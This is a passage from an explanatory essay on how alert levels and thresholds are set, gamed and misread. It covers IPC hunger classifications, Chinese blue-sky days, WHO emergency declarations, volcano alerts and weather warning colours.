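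The minimum stay doesn't delay the move to the higher level, but it can keep that level in force for days after the danger has passed. When the risk stays at the cut point, the higher level is in force 80% of the time, compared with 50% under a single cut point. The extra days matter because even short-term adjustments to a passing risk are costly, as Graff Zivin and Neidell (2008) point out in *Days of Haze*, a study of smog alerts on consecutive days.

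A service can also apply hysteresis only on the way down. If it raises the level at the original cut point but lowers it only when the estimate is two standard errors below, the level changes about once a month and never rises late. But when the risk is steady at the cut point, the level stays high 96% of the time. That may be sensible for a volcano, where people could die if they return too early, but too disruptive for an alert that closes schools.

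When the response is a payment, another solution is to make it gradual. Suppose one of the boxes in Jamaica's 2024 bond paid 30% at 950 millibars and 2 percentage points more for each millibar below that. Below 950 millibars, a one-millibar error would change the payment by $3 million, but at the 950-millibar line it could change it by $45 million. If the scale instead started from zero at 965 millibars and rose at the same rate, a one-millibar error would never change the payment by more than $3 million. A storm at 959 millibars would then bring a payment of 12%, or $18 million.

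This would cost more but would not delay payment. The bond would also pay for weaker storms, which are more common, and the World Bank's George Richardson told Fortune that more frequent payouts mean higher premiums. Jamaica could keep the price down by accepting smaller payouts after the strongest storms, when it needs money most.

Many responses to alerts can increase gradually with the estimated risk. A hospital can call in two extra nurses at one estimate and four at a higher one. But an evacuation order must have a boundary, and some households just outside it will face almost the same danger as their neighbours inside.

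## How estimates get steered around a threshold

In many schemes, someone can choose which side of a threshold a case falls on and has a reason to do so. If food aid to a district rose in proportion to the share of people who are hungry, reporting 19% instead of 21% would cut the aid by about a tenth. If aid starts only at 20%, the same change in the report would leave the district with none.

An aid agency short of money might prefer to supply an estimate above the threshold, while a government that has promised to end hunger might prefer one below it. An estimator can game the threshold without lying. Someone who believes the true figure is between 17% and 23% still has to report a single number, and can choose it knowing which alert level it will trigger.

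A single report of 19% doesn't show whether the assessor lowered it to stay below the threshold, but a pattern may appear across thousands of reports. Economists look for it with *bunching analysis*, which they also use to study how people respond to tax thresholds. They sort the estimates into narrow bins, fit a smooth curve to the bins away from the cut point, and extend the curve across the gap to estimate how many cases each bin there would contain without steering. Suppose the curve predicts 100 districts in the bin just below a cut point and 100 in each of the two bins above it, but assessors reported 130, 85 and 85. Assessors then seem to have moved about 30 districts below the cut point.

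The analysis can't show which 30 they are, or whether a report is false or reflects a real change in behaviour. People who report incomes just below a tax threshold, for example, may have falsified their returns or worked fewer hours.

### The 20% rule

The fullest evidence comes from the IPC, the five-phase hunger scale. In each country, a working group of analysts from UN organisations, charities and national institutions meets two to four times a year. The analysts review household surveys, food prices, conflict reports and other evidence, then agree in private on the share of each area's people in each phase. The area gets the highest phase that at least 20% of its people have reached, so an area with 15% in phase 4 and another 10% in phase 3 is classified as phase 3.

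The IPC calls for urgent action at Phase 3, crisis. Its classifications guide about six billion dollars of food aid a year, according to *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* (Lentz, Baylis and colleagues, 2025). Areas reported to have 15% of their people in crisis have an average population of 380,000, which means about 57,000 people in crisis per area. Those people count towards the national total, but the map shows their area only as stressed.

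Many people who use these figures suspect the working groups of inflating them. The University of Illinois' *Global measures consistently underestimate food insecurity* recounts that the IPC asked for an evaluation in 2021, and that the researchers interviewed 21 people who knew the system well. One donor said working groups had an incentive to put more people "in crisis" because it attracts money. None of the 21 worried that the groups were too cautious about phases 3 and 4.

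If groups were inflating their estimates to reach the 20% threshold, there should be too many areas at 20% or just above. Lentz and colleagues examined 9,394 area assessments from 33 countries between 2017 and 2023 and found too many just below 20% instead. Most groups round their estimates to the nearest 5%, so the bins are five points apart.

| Reported share of people in phase 3 or worse | Number of areas compared with the smooth curve |
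|---|---|
| 15% | 46% more |
| 20% | 3% fewer (could be chance) |
| 25% | 15% fewer |
| 30% | 19% fewer |

The areas missing from the upper three bins roughly add up to the surplus at 15%. The result held when the researchers fitted different curves and analyzed regions and periods separately.

The surplus at 15% is 46% of the number of areas the curve predicts there, or about 32% of the areas actually reported there. Phase 2 also includes areas with lower shares. The 46% therefore doesn't support the conclusion by Lentz and colleagues that 46% of phase 2 areas should probably be in phase 3 or worse.

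The 20% bin has nearly as many areas as expected, though most of the missing areas should come from it if groups only moved borderline areas below the threshold. Groups may have lowered some areas' estimates by ten points or more. Or they may have lowered estimates by one bin each, so that some areas from the 25% bin replaced those that left the 20% bin.

### Most of the undercount is elsewhere

For 1,849 of the assessments, in 15 countries, Lentz and colleagues also had the survey indicators that the working groups had used, such as how varied people's diets were and how often they skipped meals. Each indicator gives a separate estimate of the share of people in phase 3 or worse. A plain average of these shares gives 293.1 million people, while the groups had reported 226.9 million. The study's headline finding that the IPC misses one hungry person in five comes from this difference of 66.2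 million. Using only the indicator with the highest share in each area would raise the total to 488.2 million.

Lentz and colleagues estimate that shading estimates around the 20% threshold accounts for only 4.3 million of the 66.2 million people in this gap, or 6.5%. Threshold gaming can explain why particular areas lost their crisis label, but most of the gap exists because the groups' estimates are low in general.

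They are missing only if the average of the indicators is about right, and nobody can check that directly. The IPC trains its groups not to take a simple average. *Examining the Alignment of the CARI and IPC Food Security Assessment Systems* (Rose and Collins, 2025) found a similar gap between the IPC and an algorithm that the World Food Programme (WFP) applies to household surveys. Across 1,044 areas in 11 countries, the algorithm put an average of 42% of people in its two worst classes, and the IPC put 29% in phases 3 and 4. But three of the algorithm's four indicators are also standard inputs to the IPC. If they exaggerate hunger, for instance by treating a monotonous diet as an insufficient one, both comparisons are wrong in the same direction.

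Hardly any of this disagreement is visible in the levels. The two systems placed the same share of areas in their fourth level, and the IPC placed slightly more than the algorithm in the third. One reason is that the WFP's rule for classifying an area uses a threshold of 25% of its people instead of 20%. Someone comparing only the maps would think the two systems agreed fairly well on how much hunger there was.

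### Why the groups estimate low

Rounding is a poor explanation for the surplus of estimates at 15%. Rounding to the nearest 5% turns both 18% and 22% into 20%, which would not empty the bins above the threshold. The surplus also appears among estimates that nobody rounded. It does not come from the surveys either, because when Lentz and colleagues used the indicators to predict the groups' decisions, the predictions showed no surplus just below 20%.

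A group might also lower its estimate because food aid is already on the way. The researchers had enough data to test this only in Afghanistan, where the evidence was too weak to settle the question.

Local knowledge could justify some of the low figures. Eating wild plants is a sign of desperation in some places and an ordinary habit in others, and a good analyst will discount a misleading indicator. But the gap remained when the researchers left out any one indicator, so no single bad measure is responsible. *Inside the black box*, an earlier study of the same process, also found some evidence that groups weigh the indicators differently over time in the same place, which is harder to explain by local custom.

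Caution about conflicting evidence fits the data better. When the indicators for an area disagreed, undercounts relative to their average grew and overcounts shrank, though one would expect both to grow. The groups also did not undercount people in phase 4 or worse, where the official guidance is clearer. Kathy Baylis, one of the researchers, thinks the groups fear being accused of exaggeration, so "when in doubt, they undercount", as quoted in UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity*. If she is right, donors' suspicion of inflated numbers has helped to lower the estimates.

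That is a guess about motives, because no outsider observed the meetings. Governments may also press for low figures. Rose and Collins interviewed specialists who described government interference, manipulated data and blocked access in northern Yemen. They also draw on case studies by Maxwell and Hailey, who listed 18 kinds of constraint on collecting and analysing hunger data. All 18 were present in South Sudan and 17 in Ethiopia, two of the five countries where the IPC and the WFP's algorithm agreed least. Fear of donors and pressure from a ministry would produce the same surplus at 15%.

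### Differences within a phase

An honestly assigned phase still leaves out how hungry people are. The 20% rule can put the worse-off of two areas in the lower phase. For example, an area with 20% of its people in phase 4 and the rest well fed is classified as phase 4, while an area with 19% in phase 4 and another 70% in phase 3 is classified as phase 3.

A household in phase 3 can be short of anything up to 20% of the food energy it needs. The table in Food Security Portal's *Right‑Sizing Food Assistance* uses a standard requirement of 2,100 kilocalories per person per day and lists shortfalls from 21 kilocalories (a bite of bread) to 420 (a substantial meal).

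In *Exploring Food Gaps for Right-Sizing Food Assistance*, Rice and Vos (2026) matched household surveys from about 20 countries with the phase of the area where each household lived. One of their measures is the food consumption score, which rises with the variety of what people eat. They treat a score below 35 as a shortfall.

| Phase of the area | Average score | Households below 35 |
|---|---|---|
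| 1 | 46.4 | 33% |
| 2 | 45.2 | 35% |
| 3 | 42.4 | 42% |
| 4 | 36.4 | 59% |

A third of households in the supposedly secure areas fall short, while more than half of households in crisis areas do not. Phase 3 is meant to trigger urgent action, but it differs from phase 2 by only seven percentage points. Household scores vary far more within any one phase, with a standard deviation of about 21, than the averages vary between phases. When phases are weighted by their number of districts, an area's phase explains only about 1% of the variance in household scores.

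The score measures variety rather than quantity, the surveys may not represent each area well, and none of the matched areas was in phase 5. The IPC also uses area phases to compare places, not to select families. But going by these figures, an agency that hands out food by area phase will feed many households that could manage without it and miss many that need it.

Rice and Vos also estimated how much aid would fill the gaps, and the result depended heavily on the indicator. For Afghanistan in 2025, it was $510 million a year using the food consumption score and $311 million using a scale based on experiences of hunger. For South Sudan in 2024, the estimates ranged from $42 million to $478 million. They present these sums as illustrations, not as budgets. Someone could therefore steer a more precise scheme substantially just by choosing what to measure.

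### Blue-sky days

In the 2000s, a Chinese city recorded a "blue-sky day" when its air pollution index was 100 or less. Cities reported their own readings, and the number of blue-sky days counted in their official evaluations. Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, tested daily reports from 2001 to 2010 and found a suspicious break in the reported values at 100 in about half of the cities.

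A city could produce such a break honestly, by stopping construction work whenever the index approached 100. But Ghanem and Zhang also found that suspicious reports were more common on days when a false figure would be hardest to detect, which suggests that at least some officials were falsifying the numbers.

Better evidence came when the central government automated the monitors, so that local officials no longer handled the readings. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared reports from just before and just after each switch. Reported concentrations of PM10, a measure of coarser particle pollution, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. Actual pollution is unlikely to have risen that much in each city just as its monitors were automated. A rise that large also can't come only from days near 100, so in China, as in the IPC,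 the bunching at the threshold was probably a small part of a wider undercount.

The cheating continued after monitoring was automated. In 2016, officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton yarn into the air intakes of automatic monitors, and a court later jailed them.

### Sicily's COVID-19 figures

In Sicily, the evidence of manipulation came from wiretaps rather than statistics. From November 2020, Italy sorted its regions into coloured zones by COVID-19 risk, with the strictest limits on shops and movement in red zones. In March 2021, police put officials of Sicily's health department under house arrest. Blitz Quotidiano reported that they were accused of altering the numbers of positive cases and swab tests sent to the national health institute, and so influencing the restrictions.

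Siracusa Oggi's *Inchiesta sui dati covid in Sicilia, nelle intercettazioni spunta anche Siracusa* reported that prosecutors in Trapani investigating Sicily's covid data had three people arrested, and that the regional health minister resigned. In phone calls the police recorded, officials talked about data to "spread", apparently over several days.

Both numbers matter in a scheme like Italy's. If 100 of 1,000 tests are positive, the positive rate is 10%, and adding 250 negative tests lowers it to 8% even though every case is still reported. With spreading, a batch of cases moved from Sunday to Monday leaves this week's total and enters next week's, which may keep a region below a weekly cut point and postpone the higher alert level for a few days. If infections are rising, the later total will be even harder to hide.

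Wiretaps can reveal what particular people intended, which bunching analysis cannot, but arrests and recorded conversations do not establish guilt. The department's director, one of those under house arrest, later returned to public life and spoke at a doctors' conference on long COVID, according to BlogSicilia, but that doesn't settle whether anyone falsified the data either.

### Making the line harder to game

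The right remedy depends on what people did to the estimate. Some falsify data, as the officials in Xi'an did and as prosecutors alleged in Sicily. Others shade a judgement without writing down anything they know to be untrue, as the IPC's working groups seem to. Still others change the definition and report every number correctly. In a study of Beijing's blue-sky days, Andrews (2008) attributed part of the reported improvement to the city's decision to move its monitoring stations to less polluted areas.

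| What changes | How an outsider could detect it |
|---|---|
| The data | Compare the reports with original records or a separate instrument |
| The judgement | Compare the chosen level with the published indicators |
| The definition | Recalculate past levels under the new definition, or new levels under the old one |

Independent assessors have less reason to prefer one side of a threshold. Reported pollution in China jumped when local officials no longer controlled the readings, which shows how much it can matter who takes them. Independent assessors are harder to find for hunger, because outsiders may not know which foods are normal in a district and may be unable to reach it during a war. An AI developer that judges whether its own model has reached a capability threshold has the same conflict of interest, but there the obstacle to independent assessment is access to the model.

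Publishing the raw indicators would do more to discourage analysts from shading their estimates. Lentz and colleagues suggest that working groups explain any estimate that differs substantially from the indicators, and Rose and Collins recommend giving the groups the WFP's calculated figures as a benchmark. The WFP currently withholds those figures in countries with an active IPC process, to avoid confusing people with two sets of numbers. The countries also own much of the survey data, and Lentz and colleagues did not have permission to publish it. A public benchmark would make it riskier to shade an estimate in either direction, and it might reassure an analyst who fears being accused of exaggeration. However, groups could be tempted to copy the benchmark even when they have good reason to doubt it.

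Audits work best near the cut point, because mistakes there change the level. If the smooth curve is right, a second team reassessing 100 areas reported at 15% should move about 32 of them up a level. But if a group knows that auditors check only areas reported between 15% and 20%, it can avoid them by reporting 10%. Auditors should therefore also check a few areas chosen at random from the rest.

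None of these measures removes the incentive to shade estimates. A donor could reduce it by increasing aid gradually with the number of people in crisis, much as gradual payouts might have replaced the jumps in Jamaica's bond. An area at 15% would then get somewhat less than an area at 20%, and neither an aid agency nor an analyst would gain much by shifting the estimate. But a gradual scale would do little about the larger undercount away from the threshold, and it would give everyone a small reason to shade every estimate.

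## Why higher levels are declared late

An official who dreads the consequences of a higher alert level can delay declaring it without changing the risk estimate. Raising a level is public and expensive, and reversing it the next day is embarrassing. If the danger comes to nothing, people know whom to blame. Waiting one more day for evidence, by contrast, always seems to do little harm.

### The price of one more day

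Suppose a health official has to decide when to raise the alert level for a new outbreak, which will turn out to be either serious or harmless. If it is serious, each day of delay causes £1 million of damage. If it is harmless, raising the level wastes £10 million. Each day, there is a 10% chance that new evidence will show a harmless outbreak to be so.

When the chance of a serious outbreak is 50%, waiting a day costs an average of £0.5 million. It also saves an average of £0.5 million, because there is a 5% chance that tomorrow's evidence will prevent a £10 million mistake. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only below 50%, so a sensible scheme would set its written cut point there.

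Now suppose the official dreads the blame for a false alarm as much as a further loss of £20 million. Waiting then seems worthwhile until the chance of a serious outbreak reaches 75%. That chance rises a little with each day that passes without reassuring news, and it takes 11 days to go from 50% to 75%.

| Days after the chance reaches 50% | Chance of a serious outbreak | Average damage from waiting another day | Average saving from waiting, without blame | Average saving from waiting, with blame |
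|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | £0.50 million | £0.50 million | £1.50 million |
| 5 | 63% | £0.63 million | £0.37 million | £1.11 million |
| 11 | 76% | £0.76 million | £0.24 million | £0.72 million |

The official makes 11 separate decisions to wait one more day. If the outbreak is serious, the resulting 11-day delay does £11 million of damage. The written cut point is still 50%, but in practice the official declares the higher level at 75%.

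Blaming the official for delay as well could correct this. If the official minded the blame for each day's delay as much as losing £2 million, the working cut point would return to 50%. But it is harder to blame anyone for delay, because no single day of it stands out. Making the level easier to reverse would also help. If a false alarm wasted only £2 million and brought no blame, the best cut point would be about 17%.

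### Phase 6 in 2009

Almost immediately after introducing its 2009 pandemic phases, which measured only spread, WHO had to apply them to a new H1N1 influenza virus. It declared an international emergency on 25 April, moved to phase 5, the last before a full pandemic, on 29 April, and stayed there for six weeks. By 9 June, 73 countries had reported 26,563 confirmed cases. On 11 June, WHO's emergency committee unanimously advised moving to phase 6, and Director-General Margaret Chan announced the pandemic that evening. She added that the overwhelming majority of patients had mild symptoms and recovered quickly.

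Phase 6 was also a trigger in some governments' advance contracts with vaccine manufacturers. By the time vaccine was plentiful, public interest had waned in some countries, and tests had shown that most people needed one dose instead of two. Some governments were left with vaccine they could not use. Critics accused WHO of rushing to phase 6 to enrich the manufacturers. Intellectual Property Watch's *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination In WHO Avian Flu Response* (2010) reported a related accusation, which WHO denied, that it had removed severity from its pandemic guidelines that April.

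WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), an outside committee's review of the episode, concluded instead that WHO had delayed declaring phase 6 until the virus was undeniably spreading through communities in several regions. The committee found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the decision or tried to influence it.

It did find that WHO had contributed to the suspicion. A WHO web page had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", although the official definition depended only on spread, and WHO changed the page's wording without explanation. WHO also kept the names of the emergency committee's members secret until August 2010, when it published them and disclosed that five members and an adviser had declared potential conflicts of interest.

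The reviewers called the phases needlessly complex because there were more phases than distinct responses, and suggested cutting them to three. They also wanted WHO to measure severity separately. Two days before WHO declared phase 6, its official Keiji Fukuda had told journalists that the change would not mean people were getting sicker. He was right, but a government deciding how much vaccine to buy needed to know the severity of the disease as well as its spread.

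### Phases that trigger nothing

WHO rewrote the scheme in 2013. The current version, *Pandemic Influenza Risk Management Guidance* (2017), has four global phases: interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition. The phases take some account of how ill the virus makes people, but WHO has "uncoupled" them from what countries should do. It now advises each country to act on its own risk assessment. In 2009, governments had planned for a severe pandemic and struggled to scale their plans down for a moderate one, and WHO concedes that its earlier guidance was too rigid. In an explanatory note (2013), WHO describes the global phase as an average, so during the alert phase one country may be fighting an outbreak while another is still preparing.

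Uncoupling WHO's pandemic phases from national responses should make WHO quicker to change phase, because a mistaken change wastes less money. It also gives governments less reason to pay attention to phase changes. Nearly 200 governments now decide for themselves when to begin an expensive response, and their officials have as much reason to wait as WHO's did.

WHO kept at least one trigger. The Director-General can still declare a pandemic separately from the phases, and the 2017 guidance recognises that regulations and contracts may depend on that declaration.

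### Emergency or no emergency

Under the International Health Regulations, WHO can declare a public health emergency of international concern, its yes-or-no alarm, only for an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The Director-General consults an emergency committee of outside experts before deciding.

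For H1N1, the committee met within 48 hours of being called upon. Other emergencies took longer.

| Outbreak | First alarm | Emergency declared | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola in West Africa | 23 March 2014, when Guinea notified WHO | 8 August 2014 | 138 |
| Ebola in eastern Congo | 1 August 2018, when the government announced an outbreak | 17 July 2019 | 350 |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019, when WHO learned of pneumonia cases in Wuhan | 30 January 2020 | 30 |

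An outbreak may not meet the definition on its first day, so these intervals are not all delay. But Ebola had killed more than 900 people in several countries by the time WHO declared the West African emergency.

The Congo committee advised against a declaration three times, in October 2018 and in April and June 2019. By the June meeting the virus had reached Uganda. The acting chair, Preben Aavitsland, argued that a declaration would bring little benefit and could do a lot of harm, because other countries might restrict travel and trade. The Director-General declared the emergency in July, after a case in Goma, a large city on the Rwandan border.

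The fear of restrictions was well founded. In 2009, several countries banned pork from Mexico, the United States and Canada, although pork did not spread the virus and WHO had advised against restricting trade. But an emergency is defined by how dangerous the event is, and the committee was also considering whether declaring one would do more good than harm. A government can reasonably consider that before it acts, but when the people assigning the level do so, they raise the cut point without telling anyone.

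The COVID-19 committee first met on 22 January 2020. It split almost evenly, met again the next day and advised against a declaration. Several members thought it was too early, partly because the only choice was yes or no, and the committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level. A week later, with the virus passing between people in several countries outside China, the committee advised Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the Director-General, to declare an emergency.

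The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, set up at the request of WHO's member states, concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January, eight days before the declaration, in a passage that Tandon quotes. The panel's interim findings, as reported in Health Policy Watch's *Lacking Resources & Authority, WHO Was Too Slow To Act Against COVID-19*, also criticised the alert system, which seemed to belong to an analogue era. The Conversation's *Too late, already bolted* points out that the 2005 rules set requirements that the Director-General had to meet before acting, which is a partial defence of Tedros.

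WHO's eight-day delay may not have mattered much. Medical Xpress (2021) reported the panel's view that the world might have ended up in the same place because countries did so little after the declaration. The panel called February 2020 "a lost month". Governments had not understood that the declaration was WHO's "loudest possible alarm", according to Cyprus Mail's *WHO seeks greater powers to prevent future pandemics* (2021). Many took serious action only when their own case numbers rose sharply. WHO first described COVID-19 as a pandemic on 11 March, 41 days after declaring the emergency. Even if governments had been waiting only for that word, their delay was about five times as long as WHO's.

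### A level above the emergency

The committee that met in January 2020 had asked for a level below the emergency. Countries instead added one above it, the "pandemic emergency", which took effect in September 2025. They had agreed on it on 1 June 2024, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*. *Introductory note to Int’l Health Regulations (2005)* (Burci, 2026) describes the package of changes that included it as part of the legal reaction to COVID-19.

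According to MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025), the conditions for a declaration include a disease that threatens to spread across borders and a threat to the capacity of health systems. The Director-General can therefore act on a forecast, before hospitals fill up. This improves on the old phase 6, which required the virus to have already become established in a second region.

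But the new level would not have helped the committee on 22 January, which could not agree on whether to declare the existing one. A lower level might have helped, because a false alarm at that level would have done less harm. The pandemic emergency may also weaken the older declaration. A government that ignored that declaration in 2020, when it was WHO's highest alert, could now justify inaction by waiting for the higher one.

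### Counting deaths in Gaza

Sometimes the written rule itself delays a declaration. A famine classification requires evidence of extreme hunger, malnutrition and death. The IPC's Famine Review Committee held back on Gaza because it lacked solid data on deaths, and it was 22 August 2025 before it concluded that Gaza Governorate was in famine (phase 5). De Zwarte, de Waal and Lumey argue in *Rethinking current famine classification* that the system could not have recognised mass starvation until it was far advanced.

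The threshold for deaths is 2 per 10,000 people per day. In a city of half a million, that means 100 deaths a day, not counting deaths from injuries. Before the war, Gaza's death rate was below 0.1 per 10,000, or fewer than five deaths a day in a city of that size, so the rate had to rise more than twentyfold to reach the threshold. In rural Somalia or South Sudan, where the normal death rate is higher, a six- or sevenfold rise is enough.

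Deaths also come late in a famine. In the occupied western Netherlands in 1944, rations fell below 1,500 kilocalories a day three months before deaths began to rise. Babies whose mothers went hungry in the last third of pregnancy weighed 300 grams less than those born before the famine. De Zwarte and colleagues want the IPC to use such early signs, which currently play no part in its classification. They add that authorities who want to avoid the word "famine" can keep researchers away from the data, which lets them game the threshold without falsifying figures.

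One argument for the strict rule is that a scheme that declares famine on projections alone would sometimes be wrong, and governments accused of causing a famine would use those mistakes to discredit later findings. In March 2024, the IPC projected that famine was imminent in northern Gaza, but in June its reviewers found that the available evidence did not show that famine was under way.

From December 2023, the IPC put about 95% of Gaza's people in phase 3 or higher, and phase 3 already calls for urgent action, but it did not find famine (phase 5) until 20 months later. The delay did so much harm because governments could treat every lower phase as "not famine". Changing the mortality threshold would bring the finding forward, but it would not make anyone take phase 4 more seriously.

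### Alerts before eruptions

Volcanoes provide a better test than epidemics because there are many more examples. *An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises* (Winson, Costa and colleagues, 2014) compared alert levels with the start dates of 194 eruptions in 11 countries between 1990 and 2013.

| What the observatory did | Share of eruptions |
|---|---|
| Never raised the level | 39% |
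| Raised it only after the eruption had begun | 39% |
| Raised it, but lowered it again before the eruption | 3% |
| Raised it beforehand, but not to a high level | 14% |
| Raised it in steps to a suitably high level beforehand | 5% |

Observatories had a raised alert level in place before only about one eruption in five. Winson and colleagues suspect that some scientists hesitate to raise alerts because they fear alarming the public or driving away tourists. They advise observatories to raise levels more freely, since late and missing alerts far outnumber premature ones.

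Their own figures suggest that reluctance is not the main problem. A third of the alerts they counted, about 59, came during unrest that died down without an eruption, while 38 were still in force when an eruption began. So when observatories raised the level in advance, an eruption followed only about four times in ten. Had scientists waited until they were nearly certain, they would have been right far more often. If their estimates were roughly calibrated, many of them must have been willing to raise the level when the chance of an eruption was 40% or less.

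Lack of evidence explains more of the misses. Of the 194 eruptions, 154 were small, and small eruptions often give little or no warning. Equipment also made a large difference. Observatories raised the level in advance for 14% of eruptions at volcanoes with only one or two seismometers nearby, and for 43% at volcanoes with three or four plus other instruments.

Some of the late alerts were deliberate. When Sinabung in Indonesia sent ash 7 to 10 kilometres into the air in 2013, the national volcano agency did not declare its highest alert level, because the ash posed little risk to people on the ground. It waited until part of the summit was likely to collapse, so that evacuations would match the danger. Winson and colleagues compare alert levels with eruptions, but the agency chose its level partly by the threat to people.

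### Colours that stay up

The reasons for raising a level late can also keep it raised too long, because an attack or eruption the day after it is lowered could end the career of whoever approved the decision. A hysteresis rule also delays lowering the level, but by a margin chosen in advance.

The American terrorism scale had five colours: green, blue, yellow, orange and red. It began at yellow in March 2002 and never went lower, so in practice it had only three levels. Michael Chertoff, a former homeland security secretary, thought the country was unlikely ever to reach the lower levels, according to Deseret News' *Cut terror alerts to 3 levels, panel says*.

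A Department of Homeland Security chronology lists five nationwide orange alerts in 2002 and 2003, and officials lowered the level after 10 to 30 days each time. The difference from yellow is probably that orange meant extra patrols and overtime, so police forces and city governments had reason to want it over. Yellow cost almost nothing to maintain, so nobody stood to gain much from a move to blue, and whoever ordered it would have taken all the risk.

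The normal level for air travel was one step higher, at orange ("high"), for more than four years. In August 2006, after British police uncovered a plot against transatlantic flights, the department raised flights from Britain to red and all other flights to orange. It lowered the British flights to orange three days later. All flights were still at orange in December 2010, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010).

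In September 2009, a task force told the Homeland Security Advisory Council that the alert level goes up but "doesn't necessarily have a system for going down" (*Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009*, 2009). A council member said that New York and Washington had been at orange since the 2001 attacks. The chair replied that most of the country was at yellow and only aviation was at orange.

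The Homeland Security Advisory System Task Force proposed lowering alerts automatically within 15 days, and the system that replaced the colour-coded levels in 2011 gave each alert an end date. Under such a rule, the level falls unless an official makes a case for keeping it up.

### How much of the delay is hindsight

Inquiries into late warnings nearly always start from a disaster, which makes the warnings look later than they were. Suppose that 20 outbreaks each have a 30% chance of becoming serious, and the written threshold for the higher level is 50%. Officials correctly leave all 20 at the lower level. About six then become serious. Nobody investigates the other 14, but an inquiry into any of the six will find early signs that officials did not act on.

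In the volcano study, the accuracy rate depends heavily on whether the count starts from eruptions or from alerts. Observatories set the level about right for 19% of eruptions. Winson and colleagues get 55% when they count from alerts and treat those issued during unrest without an eruption as justified. The 55% figure overstates the observatories' performance because it leaves out the eruptions and unrest for which nobody issued an alert.

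Hindsight can also make a declaration look too early, as it did in 2009. The evidence was alarming that spring, when 58 of 899 patients in Mexican hospitals became critically ill and 41% of those 58 died. In August, advisers to the US president described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths, which turned out to be several times too high. Governments had to order vaccine before anyone knew that. The 2011 reviewers insisted on judging WHO by what it knew at the time, and by that standard it declared phase 6 late, if anything.

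The same standard gives mixed results for the three later emergencies. The Congo outbreak killed nearly 2,300 people but barely spread beyond the country, so hindsight makes the committee's three refusals to call it an international emergency look better. In West Africa, Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity treating many of the patients, said publicly in June 2014 that the epidemic was out of control, more than six weeks before WHO's declaration, so the judgment that WHO was late does not depend on hindsight. The judgment that the January 2020 declaration came eight days late depends on it only partly. The Independent Panel knew how the pandemic had developed, but about half of the emergency committee had favoured a declaration on 22 January without that knowledge.

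A committee could make such judgements easier by having each member write down, before the vote, the probability that the outbreak meets the criteria. An inquiry could then distinguish experts who underestimated the danger from those who saw it and waited. Better data would help the first group, but the second needs a level with milder consequences.

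## How the public and officials read levels

Declaring a level promptly achieves little if people misread it. The calculations of lost information assumed that readers know how likely the event is, on average, at each level. In surveys and experiments, many people do not know this and have the most trouble with the middle levels.

### Red, amber and yellow

In *The effect of likelihood and impact information on public response*, Taylor, Summers and colleagues tested how people read the Met Office's colours. In August 2019 they showed wind warnings to 550 adults in London and in Yorkshire and the Humber, who rated each warning on scales from 0 to 100. One group of 184 saw only the colour. A second group also read how likely and how severe the impacts were, and a third saw the same words with the Met Office's grid. The table gives each group's average concern.

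| What people saw | Amber, likely but moderate | Amber, unlikely but severe | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 54 | 54 (same warning) | 71 |
| Colour and words | 51 | 46 | 71 |
| Colour, words and grid | 61 | 54 | 73 |

Red caused about the same concern however much people were told. Average concern about yellow was 44 in the colour-only group, so the averages followed the official order. But 26% of that group worried more about yellow than about amber. Some were probably answering carelessly, since 12% also worried more about yellow than about red.

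Leeds University Business School's briefing for warning services, *Using categories to communicate risk information* (2026), calls yellow particularly ambiguous, perhaps because people have seen very different weather follow yellow warnings. Hundreds of people have died during yellow heat alerts.

People worried more about an amber warning for a likely moderate event than about one for an unlikely severe event. This may be reasonable, because the Met Office may issue a warning for an unlikely severe event days ahead, when it makes sense to keep checking the forecast but not yet to cancel a journey. But people may hear "unlikely" and stop paying attention, so Leeds University Business School recommends telling them exactly what to do, such as staying updated.

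A middle level also needs its own action on a factory floor. Suppose a pump's alarm sounds 100 times a month, and 20 of those alarms are real faults. The manufacturer replaces the alarm with a red light, which comes on 20 times, 14 of them for real faults, and an amber light, which comes on 80 times, 6 of them for real faults. An operator who always stops the pump at red, but stops it at amber only if a quick look finds a fault, will catch every fault with 26 stops instead of 100. If there is no time for a quick look, the operator will probably learn to ignore amber, which is a false alarm more than nine times in ten, and will miss 6 faults a month.

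Greater concern does not always lead to action. When Taylor's group surveyed people after a windstorm in 2017, those under amber warnings had seen more risk than those under yellow ones but reported no more protective action. In the 2019 experiment, however, the intention to act rose from 2.8 out of 5 at yellow to 3.2 at amber and 3.7 at red. The experiment's questions were more detailed and counted small steps such as checking for updates, which may partly explain the difference, but it is also easier to intend to act than to do so.

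Londoners were more concerned by amber warnings than people in Yorkshire and the Humber, where strong winds are more familiar. The Met Office already adjusts its warnings to each region to account for this difference in familiarity. If people in windier places discount an amber warning because they are used to wind, they are repeating an adjustment the Met Office has already made.

### Forecasters and the likelihood scale

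Severity can also affect how forecasters fill in the grid. In *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications*, Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues (2024) gave 363 weather professionals in Southeast Asia the percentage chance of an impact and asked them to tick a cell on a grid like the Flood Forecasting Centre's. A 40% chance should go in the same row whether the impact is minor or severe.

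In the main study, forecasters in Indonesia and Vietnam chose higher likelihood rows for severe impacts than for minor ones with the same stated chance. Forecasters in Malaysia and the Philippines showed no clear difference. The pilot study also included Indonesia and the Philippines, but it found an effect in the Philippines and none in Indonesia, so the differences between countries may not mean much. In every country, forecasters who judged an impact more severe also tended to choose a higher likelihood. This is weaker evidence, because a high stated chance may have made the impact look worse.

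The same forecasters then translated ticks on the grid back into percentages. They gave higher figures for severe impacts than for minor ones in the same row, most consistently in Indonesia and Vietnam. An event's severity can therefore raise its judged likelihood twice, once when a forecaster chooses the row and again when someone reads it. Few forecasters seemed aware of this. When the researchers described the practice and asked about it, 71% said they would never do it.

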